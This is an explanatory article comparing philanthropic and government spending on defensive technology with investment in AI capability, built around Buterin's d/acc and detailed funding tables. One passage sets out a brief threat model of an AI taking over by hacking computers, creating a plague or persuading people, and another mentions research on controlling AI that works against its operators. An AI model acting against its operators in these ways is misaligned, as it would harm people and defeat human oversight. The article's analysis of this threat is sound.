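# Spending on defensive technology compared with investment in AI capability

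## What is being compared, and why does the comparison matter?

Defensive technology means tools that mainly make attacks or accidents less likely or less harmful. Examples include software that resists break-ins, sensors that detect a new virus in sewage, and artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. The term does not mean military technology. Advocates of defensive technology think society can live with powerful and dangerous inventions as long as protective ones arrive in time. Capability investment is money spent on making AI systems more powerful or on the computers that train and run them.

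Critics of relying on defensive technology say that philanthropies and governments spend hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars a year on defensive tools, while companies invest hundreds of billions in AI. They conclude that a strategy of relying on defense will fail for lack of money. The published ratios between the two sums differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and whether the critics' conclusion follows depends on what each sum includes and which danger one has in mind.

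### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, gave the strategy its best-known form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed with technology enthusiasts that delaying progress does great harm, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. Because some inventions make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to defend against attack, he proposed speeding up the defensive ones, under the label d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

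The list includes political words because, Buterin argues, people end up needing a protector where attack is easy, and the protector may never give the power back. They can do without one where defense is easy, and he gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped a loose federation of cantons survive. He still held this view in late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he wrote an essay then that opposed a plan for one supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead in AI, and argued for distributed defenses instead. Rob Wiblin, a podcast interviewer at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, called it a little miracle that the original essay had won praise both from people who wanted to speed AI up and from people who wanted to slow it down.

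Buterin sorts defensive tools into four domains. Two lie in what he calls the world of atoms:

- **Physical defense** works at large scale. It includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains and not from the blast or the first radiation.
- **Biological defense** works at small scale. Buterin lists air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, wastewater monitoring and vaccines. He would like the world to get from the start of an outbreak to a vaccine or similar treatment, one that people can make locally and give themselves, within a month.

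The other two lie in the world of bits, and what separates them is how hard it is to agree on who the attacker is:

- **Cyber defense** covers the easy cases. If someone hacks into a wallet, everyone can see who is at fault. The tools include security chips in phones and browsers that keep an application away from the rest of the computer.
- **Information defense** covers the disputed cases, such as a misleading post. Buterin's favorite tool here is Community Notes, a feature of the social network Twitter that attaches a correction to a post when users across the political spectrum approve of it.

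AI safety research fits the definition of defensive technology given above, but it has no separate domain in Buterin's scheme. A spending total that strictly follows his four domains will therefore differ from one that starts with AI safety and adds the rest.

The idea predates its current name. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into advice for research funders, including governments and philanthropies. It also recommended speeding up safer substitutes for risky technologies.

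### Why profit might not pay for it

Funding has been a concern of d/acc from the start. Buterin argued in his first essay that the formula "maximize profit" will not automatically find the right directions. He cited solar panels, which he said improved so much because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. Thirteen months later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gave a more specific reason, which is that d/acc projects try to avoid the central points of control that many ordinary business models need. For example, a team that publishes a vaccine recipe for anyone to copy has little left to sell.

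Economists would call defensive technology a public good, because it benefits large numbers of people whether or not they have paid for it. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), a sympathetic response, makes this connection and gives the example of Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He objects that Buterin's d/acc leaves open the main question of how to make safety and security more profitable.

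The claim is easy to overstate, since some defensive work is profitable. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First opened a program for defensive companies after Buterin's essay appeared, with an option to invest $250,000 in each. Buterin says that several groups funded by Balvi, an organization that backs open-source work against airborne disease, are building successful businesses. Private investors are therefore likely to fund defenses that companies can charge for, and to underfund those whose benefits spread to everyone. Clean air in public buildings is probably underfunded for this reason, as is alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with giving AI systems the right goals, which Buterin said in 2023 "lacks economic incentives".

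### The argument from unequal funding

The critics' argument, in which the ratios do their work, runs like this:

1. Defense keeps people safe only if it is ready before the danger it is meant to stop.
2. How soon it is ready depends on the resources that go into it.
3. Far more resources go into making AI more capable than into defense.
4. Therefore defense will fall behind.

Advocates of defense accept step 1. Bostrom wanted defenses against tiny self-replicating machines in place before many independent powers could build the offensive kind, and Buterin writes of making sure that protective technologies "come fast enough" for a world of superintelligent AI. The objection to the first essay that Buterin found most compelling was that half a century would be enough time to build protective technologies, but if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, accelerating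 defense will not be enough and somebody has to slow down the dangerous technologies.

Buterin responded by looking for ways to gain time. He would begin with legal liability for the harm that AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He calls both measures stopgaps, because a laptop can probably do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. They still matter to the funding argument because Step 1 compares two dates, and a pause moves one of them without any extra defensive spending.

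Nielsen has a different worry, which is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could end civilization and that anyone could easily make if they knew how. The only sensible policy against those might be never to learn the recipe. If such technologies exist, no budget satisfies step 1, and the ratio doesn't matter. If they don't exist, d/acc seems very sensible to Nielsen.

Step 3 can be checked against spending figures, and the next several sections do this, first for defense and then for AI capability. Evaluating step 2 and the inference from step 3 to step 4 takes more than spending figures. The inference assumes that a dollar buys about as much progress on one side as on the other, and that money spent on AI is money spent on offense. Later sections examine both assumptions, using models of offense and defense and evidence on what attacks and protection cost.

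Buterin has grounds to reject both of them. In 2023 he wrote that "a medium amount of funding" could produce a world well hardened against airborne pandemics. That claim is about an absolute sum, so its truth doesn't depend on how much companies spend on data centers. He did not say how much "medium" is, which makes the claim hard to check. In 2025 he counted AI itself among the tools that let defenders work faster. If he is right, some of the money the critics count as AI investment also helps defense.

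### Three kinds of threat

A spending gap also means different things for different dangers.

One danger is that people will misuse AI, such as a criminal who has a model search for a hole in a hospital's network, or someone who wants its help designing a pathogen. Investment in capability raises this danger because a better model can give them more help. But the hospital can use the same model to find the hole and close it. The outcome depends on who finds the hole first, and on how the cost of breaking in compares with the cost of the repair. A ratio of total budgets doesn't measure either of these.

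AI systems that act against their operators' wishes are a different problem. Buterin considers three ways an AI could take over the world: hacking our computers, creating a plague, or persuading us to trust it or distrust each other. Cyber, biological and information defense address these in turn, so the hospital's repaired network helps against a rogue AI as well as a human thief. But all three only limit what a hostile system can do, and preventing the hostility is the job of AI safety research. The ratio matters most for this problem, because the systems that investors are paying to make more capable are also the possible adversaries.

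Other dangers, mainly natural pandemics, would exist even if nobody had ever built an AI. Buterin expects more pandemics because of crowded cities, air travel and factory farming. Investment in AI does not make an influenza virus more contagious. Whether the world spends enough on protection from pandemics therefore depends on how much harm one would do and how much of that harm money could prevent, and hardly at all on the size of the AI industry.

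The three categories overlap in practice, which makes a budget hard to divide among them. Bostrom observed that the measures that contain ordinary epidemics would also reduce the risk from the worst natural and engineered pandemics. A good air filter works the same way whether the virus came from a farm, a terrorist using a chatbot, or an AI pursuing its own goals. The filter's cost can go under any one of the three headings, or under all of them, and the choice changes the ratio of defensive spending to AI investment.

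### Some terms from accounting

Most quarrels over the figures turn on a few distinctions. The sums in the examples that follow are invented.

A *flow* is money spent in a year, and a *stock* is a total held or built up at one date. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion and gives $50 million a year to defensive projects, while a company spends $10 billion a year on data centers. The company's yearly spending is 200 times the foundation's yearly giving and 10 times the foundation's wealth. Only the first ratio compares two flows, but the second gives some idea of what the foundation could do in an emergency.

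A *commitment* is money promised, often over several years, and a *disbursement* is money paid out. If a government announces $500 million for vaccine research over five years and pays laboratories $60 million in the first year, a newspaper can truthfully report the $500 million. The laboratories have so far received less than the average of $100 million promised for each year.

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets, which for AI means mostly data centers and chips. *Operating spending* covers running expenses such as salaries, electricity and rent. Adding the two across companies can count the same assets twice. If a cloud company builds a data center for $8 billion and an AI developer rents part of it for $1 billion a year, the $8 billion is capex for the owner and the $1 billion is operating spending for the tenant. A total that includes both counts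 some of the same machines twice. If the tenant raised its $1 billion by selling shares to investors, and the total also includes venture investment, those machines are counted a third time.

*Dual use* means that a technology serves both attack and defense. A company might spend $10 million on a program that finds flaws in other software, which owners will use to make repairs and thieves will use to break in. Bostrom regarded advances that help offense and defense equally as neutral for security, as a general rule, which would exclude the $10 million from both sides of the comparison. Nielsen doubts that anyone can draw the line cleanly, since most technologies are in some sense dual use. Buterin concedes that some cases are ambiguous but does not think they defeat the principle. That may be good enough for a philosophy of technology, but it is a bigger problem for a spending ratio, because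 the largest ambiguous case is the general-purpose AI model. The cost of training one counts as capability investment even when a hospital is using the model to patch its network.

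## How much do philanthropies spend on defensive technology?

Philanthropies promised about $640 million for defensive technology in 2025 and will probably promise about $1.8 billion in 2026. These are middle estimates. Defensible totals range from $450 million to $720 million for 2025 and from $1.0 billion to $2.3 billion for 2026, mostly because large funders announce grants years before they finish paying them and several publish only a target for the year.

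Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about three quarters of the 2025 money and two thirds of the 2026 money. Most of what it gives away comes from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The best starting point for the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept up to date by Manifund, a small grantmaking platform. It covered thirteen funders on November 1.

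The table shows the middle estimate in millions of dollars. "Paid" means the money has been disbursed, and "promised" means it has been committed, even if the paperwork is unfinished. "Estimated" covers targets, forecasts and outsiders' guesses.

| Funder | AI safety, 2025 | AI safety, 2026 | Biosecurity, 2025 | Biosecurity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409, promised | 1,000, estimated | 65, promised | 150, promised |
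| OpenAI Foundation | 0, paid | 130, promised | 0, paid | part of the 130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60, promised | 200, estimated | no figure | no figure |
| Macroscopic | 30, estimated | 65, estimated | no figure | no figure |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29, promised | 63, promised | 3, promised | part of the 63 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10, promised | 20, estimated | no figure | no figure |
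| Future of Life Institute | 7, promised | 7, estimated | no figure | no figure |
| d/acc-labelled and crypto-derived funds | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Smaller AI safety funders | 22, estimated | 147, estimated | no figure | no figure |
| Total | 567 | 1,632 | 68 | 150 |

The totals measure promised funding. Funders announce awards, but few later report how much they paid out in a given year, and the only entries marked "paid" are zeros.

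### The largest charity and the smaller funders

In 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, gave no money to defensive technology in the sense used here. It ended the year with more assets than any other American charity and gave away about $41 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that money went to 208 community organizations in unrestricted grants, which the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes as support for local communities.

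In 2026 the Foundation began to fund defensive technology. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs its "AI resilience" program, announced in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. According to his *Resilience in the age of AI*, the program covers protection against engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The last area fits the definition of defensive technology only loosely. As of November the Foundation had not published a list of the grants, so outsiders cannot divide the $130 million among the four areas, and the table lists the whole sum under AI safety.

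The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave a much larger figure in December, reporting in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million. Much of that money is for purposes other than defense, including $100 million promised for work on Alzheimer's and other diseases and $50 million for community nonprofits. The Foundation is also spending more than $125 million on scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, expect these to help drug developers and other medical researchers. Better data on epidemics might also help in a pandemic, but by that standard most of medicine would count as defense.

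The other amounts in the table are smaller. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it directs is theirs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also from Moskovitz. It recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025, including about $29 million for AI work and $2.6 million for biosecurity. The rest was for various other subjects, some of them unrelated to defense, such as fertility. Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, lists eight grants for 2025 that add up to $7.08 million. It has published no total for 2026, so the table repeats the 2025 total.

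Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, including grants for animal welfare and democracy. The table uses $65 million, halfway between that maximum and the $30 million Macroscopic gave in 2025.

The biosecurity column is the weakest part of the estimate because it covers two funders focused mainly on preventing catastrophes and leaves out the large health foundations that pay for vaccines and disease surveillance for other reasons. The column has grown quickly. Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026.

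The AI safety columns, by contrast, are too broad, because they include training courses, forecasting, policy work and campaigns as well as technical research. Tallinn's priorities, for example, include liability laws and speed limits on AI development. Counting only tools would lower these figures, but the funders don't publish enough detail to show by how much.

### How the funder bulletin arrives at its figures

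The July 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin estimated Longview's giving for the year at $350 million, second only to Coefficient's. The running total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubling that $177 million increase gives $354 million for the full year.

Doubling assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, so it counts a single large spring grant twice. It also assumes that the website's total rose when the money moved, which is doubtful. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The two years together may come to nearly $90 million, which would leave almost nothing for 2018 to 2023. More likely, the website was out of date or Longview changed what it counted, and some of the apparent half-year increase was probably older money. Manifund has since replaced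 the $350 million with $200 million, a target from Longview's hiring materials. Longview has taken those materials down and now promises only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

For Coefficient, Manifund adds up two public grant lists. In the current edition, the fund for AI lists $324.3 million for 2025 and a broader fund for catastrophic risks lists $85.0 million, which gives the $409 million in the table. Manifund acknowledges that both lists omit unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a September post, puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million. Those three subjects are only part of its AI work, but the amount already exceeds the AI fund's entire public list, which shows that the list is incomplete.

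For 2026 the gap is enormous. The two lists together showed $286.9 million in mid-October, while Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August alone and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. At least three grants are missing from the lists:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new research organization
- more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their operators
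- $10 million toward an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw other mathematicians into AI safety

Public grant lists are therefore a poor guide to spending in the current year and only a fair guide to the year before. Their totals also sometimes fall. Between mid-September and October 1, the 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates of some grants or moved them to another category.

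Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, but in its post, Coefficient assigns it to AI and reports biosecurity separately. The table uses Coefficient's classification. If Manifund's description is right, the 2026 total is about $150 million too high.

Other billion-dollar figures are easy to confuse with this one. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient will give away $2 billion in 2026, but that covers every cause it supports, including animal welfare and global health. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes a separate commitment from Coefficient to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to cost-effective ways of saving and improving lives.

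In the November edition, the thirteen funders' expected giving for 2026 totals $1.85 billion, compared with about $1.79 billion in the July edition. The totals are close partly by luck, because Longview's figure fell by $150 million while the other changes, including $100 million for the newly listed Astralis Foundation, added $209 million.

### What a $160 million grant does to a yearly total

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever is $160 million to Resolution, which does mathematically rigorous alignment research and is led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Of that, $108 million is unconditional. Resolution will get the other $52 million only if it hires well and needs the computing power.

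An accountant could record this grant under 2026 in at least three ways: as the full $160 million promised, as the $108 million promised unconditionally, or as the amount Resolution will spend in a year. That amount is $36 million if we assume the unconditional money lasts three years. The highest and lowest figures differ by $124 million, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

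Other large grants also cover several years. Redwood's $70 million covers two years, and Coefficient has renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, with $68 million over three years. The commitments to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch total $298 million, or about $111 million a year if Resolution's funding covers three years, as assumed above, and all its conditions are met.

Because Coefficient's giving is growing quickly, the installments it pays on older grants in a given year are too small to offset the installments of new grants that fall in later years. They would roughly balance if giving were steady. Its AI commitments went from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Suppose it pays half of every grant in the year it promises the money and half in the next. Recipients would then get about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026,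 the latter being half of $351 million plus half of $1 billion.

The amount promised is still the better measure for some purposes, since a research group hires people and signs leases based on money it has yet to receive. But it isn't comparable to what a company spends in a single year, and many published comparisons treat it as if it were.

### Money that appears twice

Many funders in this field give to one another, so adding up their announcements can count the same money more than once. Suppose a foundation grants $10 million to a fund, the fund keeps $1 million for its own costs and grants $9 million to a laboratory, and the laboratory announces that it has raised $9 million. Adding the two grants and the laboratory's announced total gives $28 million, although the foundation gave only $10 million. To avoid this error, one has to count all the money where it first leaves a donor or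 all of it where it finally arrives.

Double counting is hard to avoid because funders and recipients announce the same money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by an AI safety research group, names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. All three have their own lines in the table, so adding FAR.AI's $30 million would count much of it again. Government and private money also overlap. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a pool with contributions from Schmidt Sciences, several AI companies and others. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* values the pool at £27 million, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* promises it $7.5 million. That $7.5 million could therefore be counted in both a government total and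 a company total.

How much of the bulletin's $1.85 billion might be double counting? The visible overlaps are these:

- Moskovitz is paying $29 million of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes in 2026, and Coefficient may include that sum in its own total.
- Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund, expects to grant $45 million in its first round. Its backers include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed.
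- BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, will make about $11 million in small grants and gets much of its own money from Coefficient.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has sent almost $3 million through Manifund.

If all of these dollars were counted twice, the total would be overstated by $88 million, or just under 5 percent. That supports Manifund, which warns readers about double counting but does not expect it to change the overall picture. A larger overlap may be hidden, because Longview directs other people's money and does not name most of its donors. If a donor follows Longview's advice and also publishes a list of grants, the same money is counted twice.

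Coefficient has also begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in firms that its policy grants might affect. Because the company gets capital for defensive work and the charity gets an asset, the full amount could correctly be counted as both biosecurity funding and malaria funding.

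### The $2.879 billion map

In October 2026 the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of what she calls AI doom, published a map of the movement's funding. Its total is $2.879 billion, more than four times the middle estimate for 2025 and well above the one for 2026, though all three figures can be correct.

The map combines past grants, transfers between organizations and projections of future giving. The annual estimate covers a single year through December and is meant to exclude transfers. The middle estimates for AI safety in 2025 and 2026 add up to $2.2 billion. Coefficient's $168 million from 2024 brings the sum to almost $2.4 billion, before counting any other funder's earlier grants. A cumulative total near $2.9 billion is therefore unsurprising and doesn't imply that any single year was unusual.

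Weiss-Blatt also studies influence, which is a different question from how much was spent on defensive work. Fortune (2025) reported that she has spent years documenting hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it, and that she traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin. At that time she put the donors' combined total at more than $1 billion. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Transfers are relevant to a study of influence because they show which groups depend on which. They don't help measure spending on defensive work, and neither does most of the spending on campaigns. The $2.879 billion is not a yearly budget.

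Manifund's grant database, Trace, also grows whenever somebody enters an old grant. *Announcing Trace*, which introduced the database in August 2026, gave a total of $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants, the earliest from 2003. By November 1 the total had reached $3.5 billion. Some of that $700 million rise may come from old grants, so it is weak evidence of the pace of giving.

Trace is useful for looking up who has funded whom, but its grand total is uncertain. An AI model assigned most of the labels that sort grants by cause, and some may be wrong. Where a funder reports nothing, Manifund enters its best guess, and these guesses can make up a large share of a funder's record. Trace credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund with $47 million over its lifetime, but individual grants account for only 9 percent of that. It puts the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while Manifund's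 own bulletin puts it at $40 million. Trace and Weiss-Blatt's map are similar in size, but that doesn't corroborate either one, because they include different things and draw on many of the same public records.

### Nobody keeps a tally of d/acc spending

The d/acc line in the table is empty because no one has added up what d/acc funders spend. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) found that nobody had comprehensively mapped the field or checked which projects deliver on their defensive claims. Owocki, a co-founder of Gitcoin, which funds open-source projects in the Ethereum community, called the field "a banner without an army" and proposed that the Ethereum community become its main funder.

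Spending on d/acc would be difficult to total even with access to every account. Owocki's list of candidates includes deepfake detectors, privacy tools, community energy and local food production, and few AI safety funders would put the last two in the same budget as alignment research. Some of his projects are businesses that need investors, and others will never earn anything. Most work that fits Buterin's definition also does not use his label. Nearly everything in the table protects people from some technological danger, so it is d/acc in substance. The only missing figure is for money that is labelled d/acc, or that comes from cryptocurrency fortunes and appears nowhere else.

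The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, the money does not seem to have materialized, and the promise has disappeared from the fund's website. Total spending by crypto-derived funds is still above zero, because Balvi, which funds work on airborne disease, certainly spends something. The high case below allows $20 million for these funds because no better figure is available.

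### Low, middle and high totals

The low case is meant to approximate the money that recipients could have used during the year. It spreads Coefficient's commitments over two years, as above. It assumes that the OpenAI Foundation has paid about 27 percent of its resilience grants, roughly the share of all its approved grants that it had paid by late September. Where a funder has only a target for 2026, the low case repeats the 2025 figure. It also removes Moskovitz's $29 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

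The high case takes nearly every announcement at face value. It includes Longview's $350 million from the July bulletin, Manifund's guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, and Macroscopic's full ceiling. It assumes that Coefficient's catastrophic-risk fund is in addition to the totals in the September post. It also extrapolates Coefficient's biosecurity giving through early September to the full year, which has the same weakness as the method that inflated Longview's figure. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

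| Funder | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2026, low | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 260 | 436 | 676 | 1,046 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 35 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 75 | 60 | 350 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 | 29 | 34 | 63 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Future of Life Institute | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
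| d/acc-labelled and crypto-derived funds | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Smaller AI safety funders | 7 | 42 | 68 | 218 |
| Biosecurity, all funders | 50 | 68 | 108 | 217 |
| Total | 453 | 717 | 1,028 | 2,291 |

The middle totals in the first table are $635 million for 2025 and $1,782 million for 2026. The smaller funders in the 2026 middle case are Astralis ($100 million), the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund ($25 million), and three others ($22 million combined). That case leaves out Lightcone Commons and BlueDot because so much of their money comes from funders already listed separately. Leaving them out probably makes the total a little too low, and including Moskovitz's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund may make it too high by a similar amount.

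For 2026, the high total is more than twice the low one, and Coefficient and Longview account for over half of the difference. If Coefficient disclosed how much it paid out during the year, and Longview how much it directed to grantees, that would narrow the range more than any further research on the small funders. All three cases leave out health foundations and donors who publish nothing, so philanthropic spending to protect people from pandemics could exceed even the high total.

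## How much do governments spend on defensive technology?

Governments spend about $150 million a year on AI safety and on defenses built with AI (the narrow tier). Adding older kinds of protection against hackers and epidemics brings the total to about $5.4 billion a year (the broad tier). Both totals are rough because several programs publish only a multi-year sum and the figures for the largest protective agencies are from 2024 or earlier. The British and American budgets for testing AI models do come from current official documents. Most of the money counted is British or American, so the true world totals are higher.

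### Public money for AI safety

The UK AI Security Institute has the largest budget in the narrow tier. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and funds research on keeping them under control. DSIT (2025), Britain's science and technology department, planned to give it £240 million over the four financial years from April 2026. Turning that into dollars for the calendar year 2026 takes three steps:

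1. £240 million over four years is £60 million a year.
2. British financial years begin in April, so the first quarter of 2026 belongs to the previous year, when the budget was £66 million. A quarter of £66 million plus three quarters of £60 million is £61.5 million.
3. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) equates £600 million with $800 million, or $1.33 to the pound. At that rate, £61.5 million is $82 million.

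A comparison that used the four-year sum would credit Britain with $320 million, nearly four times too much.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, none of which counts toward 2026 spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists this as a lump sum. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

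The same announcement applies the word "security" loosely to its package. The items under its security heading add up to £415 million, not £600 million: £120 million for the institute, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Treasury also promised £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies, which is closer to capability investment. OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but gifts from companies don't belong in a government total.

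The institute's Alignment Project also mixes public and private money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share of the £27 million pool at £5.6 million. At most about £21 million is therefore public, and probably less, because Microsoft and other private backers contributed. Some of the public share may come from the institute's own budget, so the middle estimate adds nothing for the project, to avoid counting that money twice.

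Britain's other program in this tier is Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave it a budget of £59 million, or about $20 million a year if it lasts four years. Counting ARIA's entire 2026/27 budget of £220 million would overstate the program's annual spending by a factor of about fifteen.

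### The American testing center

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does similar testing on about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Published figures for its budget differ slightly. Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allowed "up to" $10 million for the center out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. Members of the U.S. House (2026) treated the $10 million as an allocation, not a ceiling, in a letter asking for more. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the center's existing base as $11 million, the figure used here.

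NIST has requested an increase of $16 million for fiscal 2027, to a total of $27 million. It would hire 34 people and publish eight evaluations of advanced models that year instead of four. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the new total as $28 million. The totals probably differ because the update measures the increase against the budget Congress passed, while the formal request first adjusts that budget for inflation.

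Congress had not passed either figure by late 2026. In November, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans proposed $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, without a separate amount for the center.

Even after Congress passes a budget, an agency's spending can differ from it. Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025, but NIST obligated, or legally committed to spend, only $38 million. For fiscal 2026, it planned to obligate $70 million against a new budget of $56 million. Its budget therefore grew by about 10 percent, while its planned obligations were more than 80 percent higher than the previous year's obligations.

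Only some of the center's work is defensive. Its tests of whether AI can help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons clearly are, but NIST also justifies the increase as a way to speed up AI innovation and spread American AI abroad. The full $11 million is therefore a generous estimate of defensive spending, and counting all $56 million of NIST's AI work would include a good deal of general measurement science.

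### Software repair and the other institutes

Two American research agencies have funded AI that finds and fixes software flaws. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with support from its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran a two-year contest with $29.5 million in prizes. That is about $15 million a year, but the contest ended in August 2025, so it adds nothing to spending in 2026. ARPA-H has a separate program, worth more than $50 million, to help hospitals patch their equipment automatically. If the program lasts four years, that is about $13 million a year.

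Canada set up its AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and Japan's institute sits inside a government agency for information technology, so their safety budgets are hard to separate from those of their parent bodies. The total includes a guess of $20 million for the two together. Even if the right figure is three times as large, the narrow tier stays below $200 million.

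Ordinary research grants are a bigger omission. A national science agency may fund a professor's work on making neural networks reliable under a heading such as computer science, and no budget line would identify the money as AI safety spending.

### Hackers and epidemics

The older protective agencies have much larger budgets. Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, about $2.9 billion for fiscal 2024, nearly twenty times the total for the narrow tier.

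The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies. It had about $1 billion in 2024, and a related program that buys such products for the national stockpile had another $0.8 billion. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund, asked for $3.5 billion for the five years from 2022, and donors pledged about $1.5 billion at its first fundraising summit for that period. Spread over five years, the pledges come to about $300 million a year and the request to $700 million. The broad total includes $500 million a year for CEPI, although some of that comes from foundations.

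The broad tier costs more than the narrow tier because it pays to protect whole populations. A stockpile has to hold enough doses for millions of people, and many of those doses expire and need replacing. Network defenders have to be on duty every night, whether or not anyone attacks. Most narrow programs pay for researchers and computing time, and a few hundred people can test every important AI model in the world.

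The boundary of the broad tier is also arbitrary. The White House's fiscal 2025 budget request put cybersecurity spending at $13 billion across all civilian agencies, including CISA. Most of that pays for agencies to protect their own computers. Using the $13 billion figure instead of CISA's budget would nearly triple the broad total. There are also smaller items within budgets not usually considered defensive technology. *Homeland Security*, the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary of the fiscal 2026 bill, lists $38 million for radiation detectors within $18.3 billion for customs and border protection.

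### Should the older budgets count?

These budgets pay for defenses that work whether or not an attack involves AI. Leaving them out would imply that governments do almost nothing about two of the dangers that most concern advocates of defensive technology. It would also make the public effort look new, when much of it is decades old.

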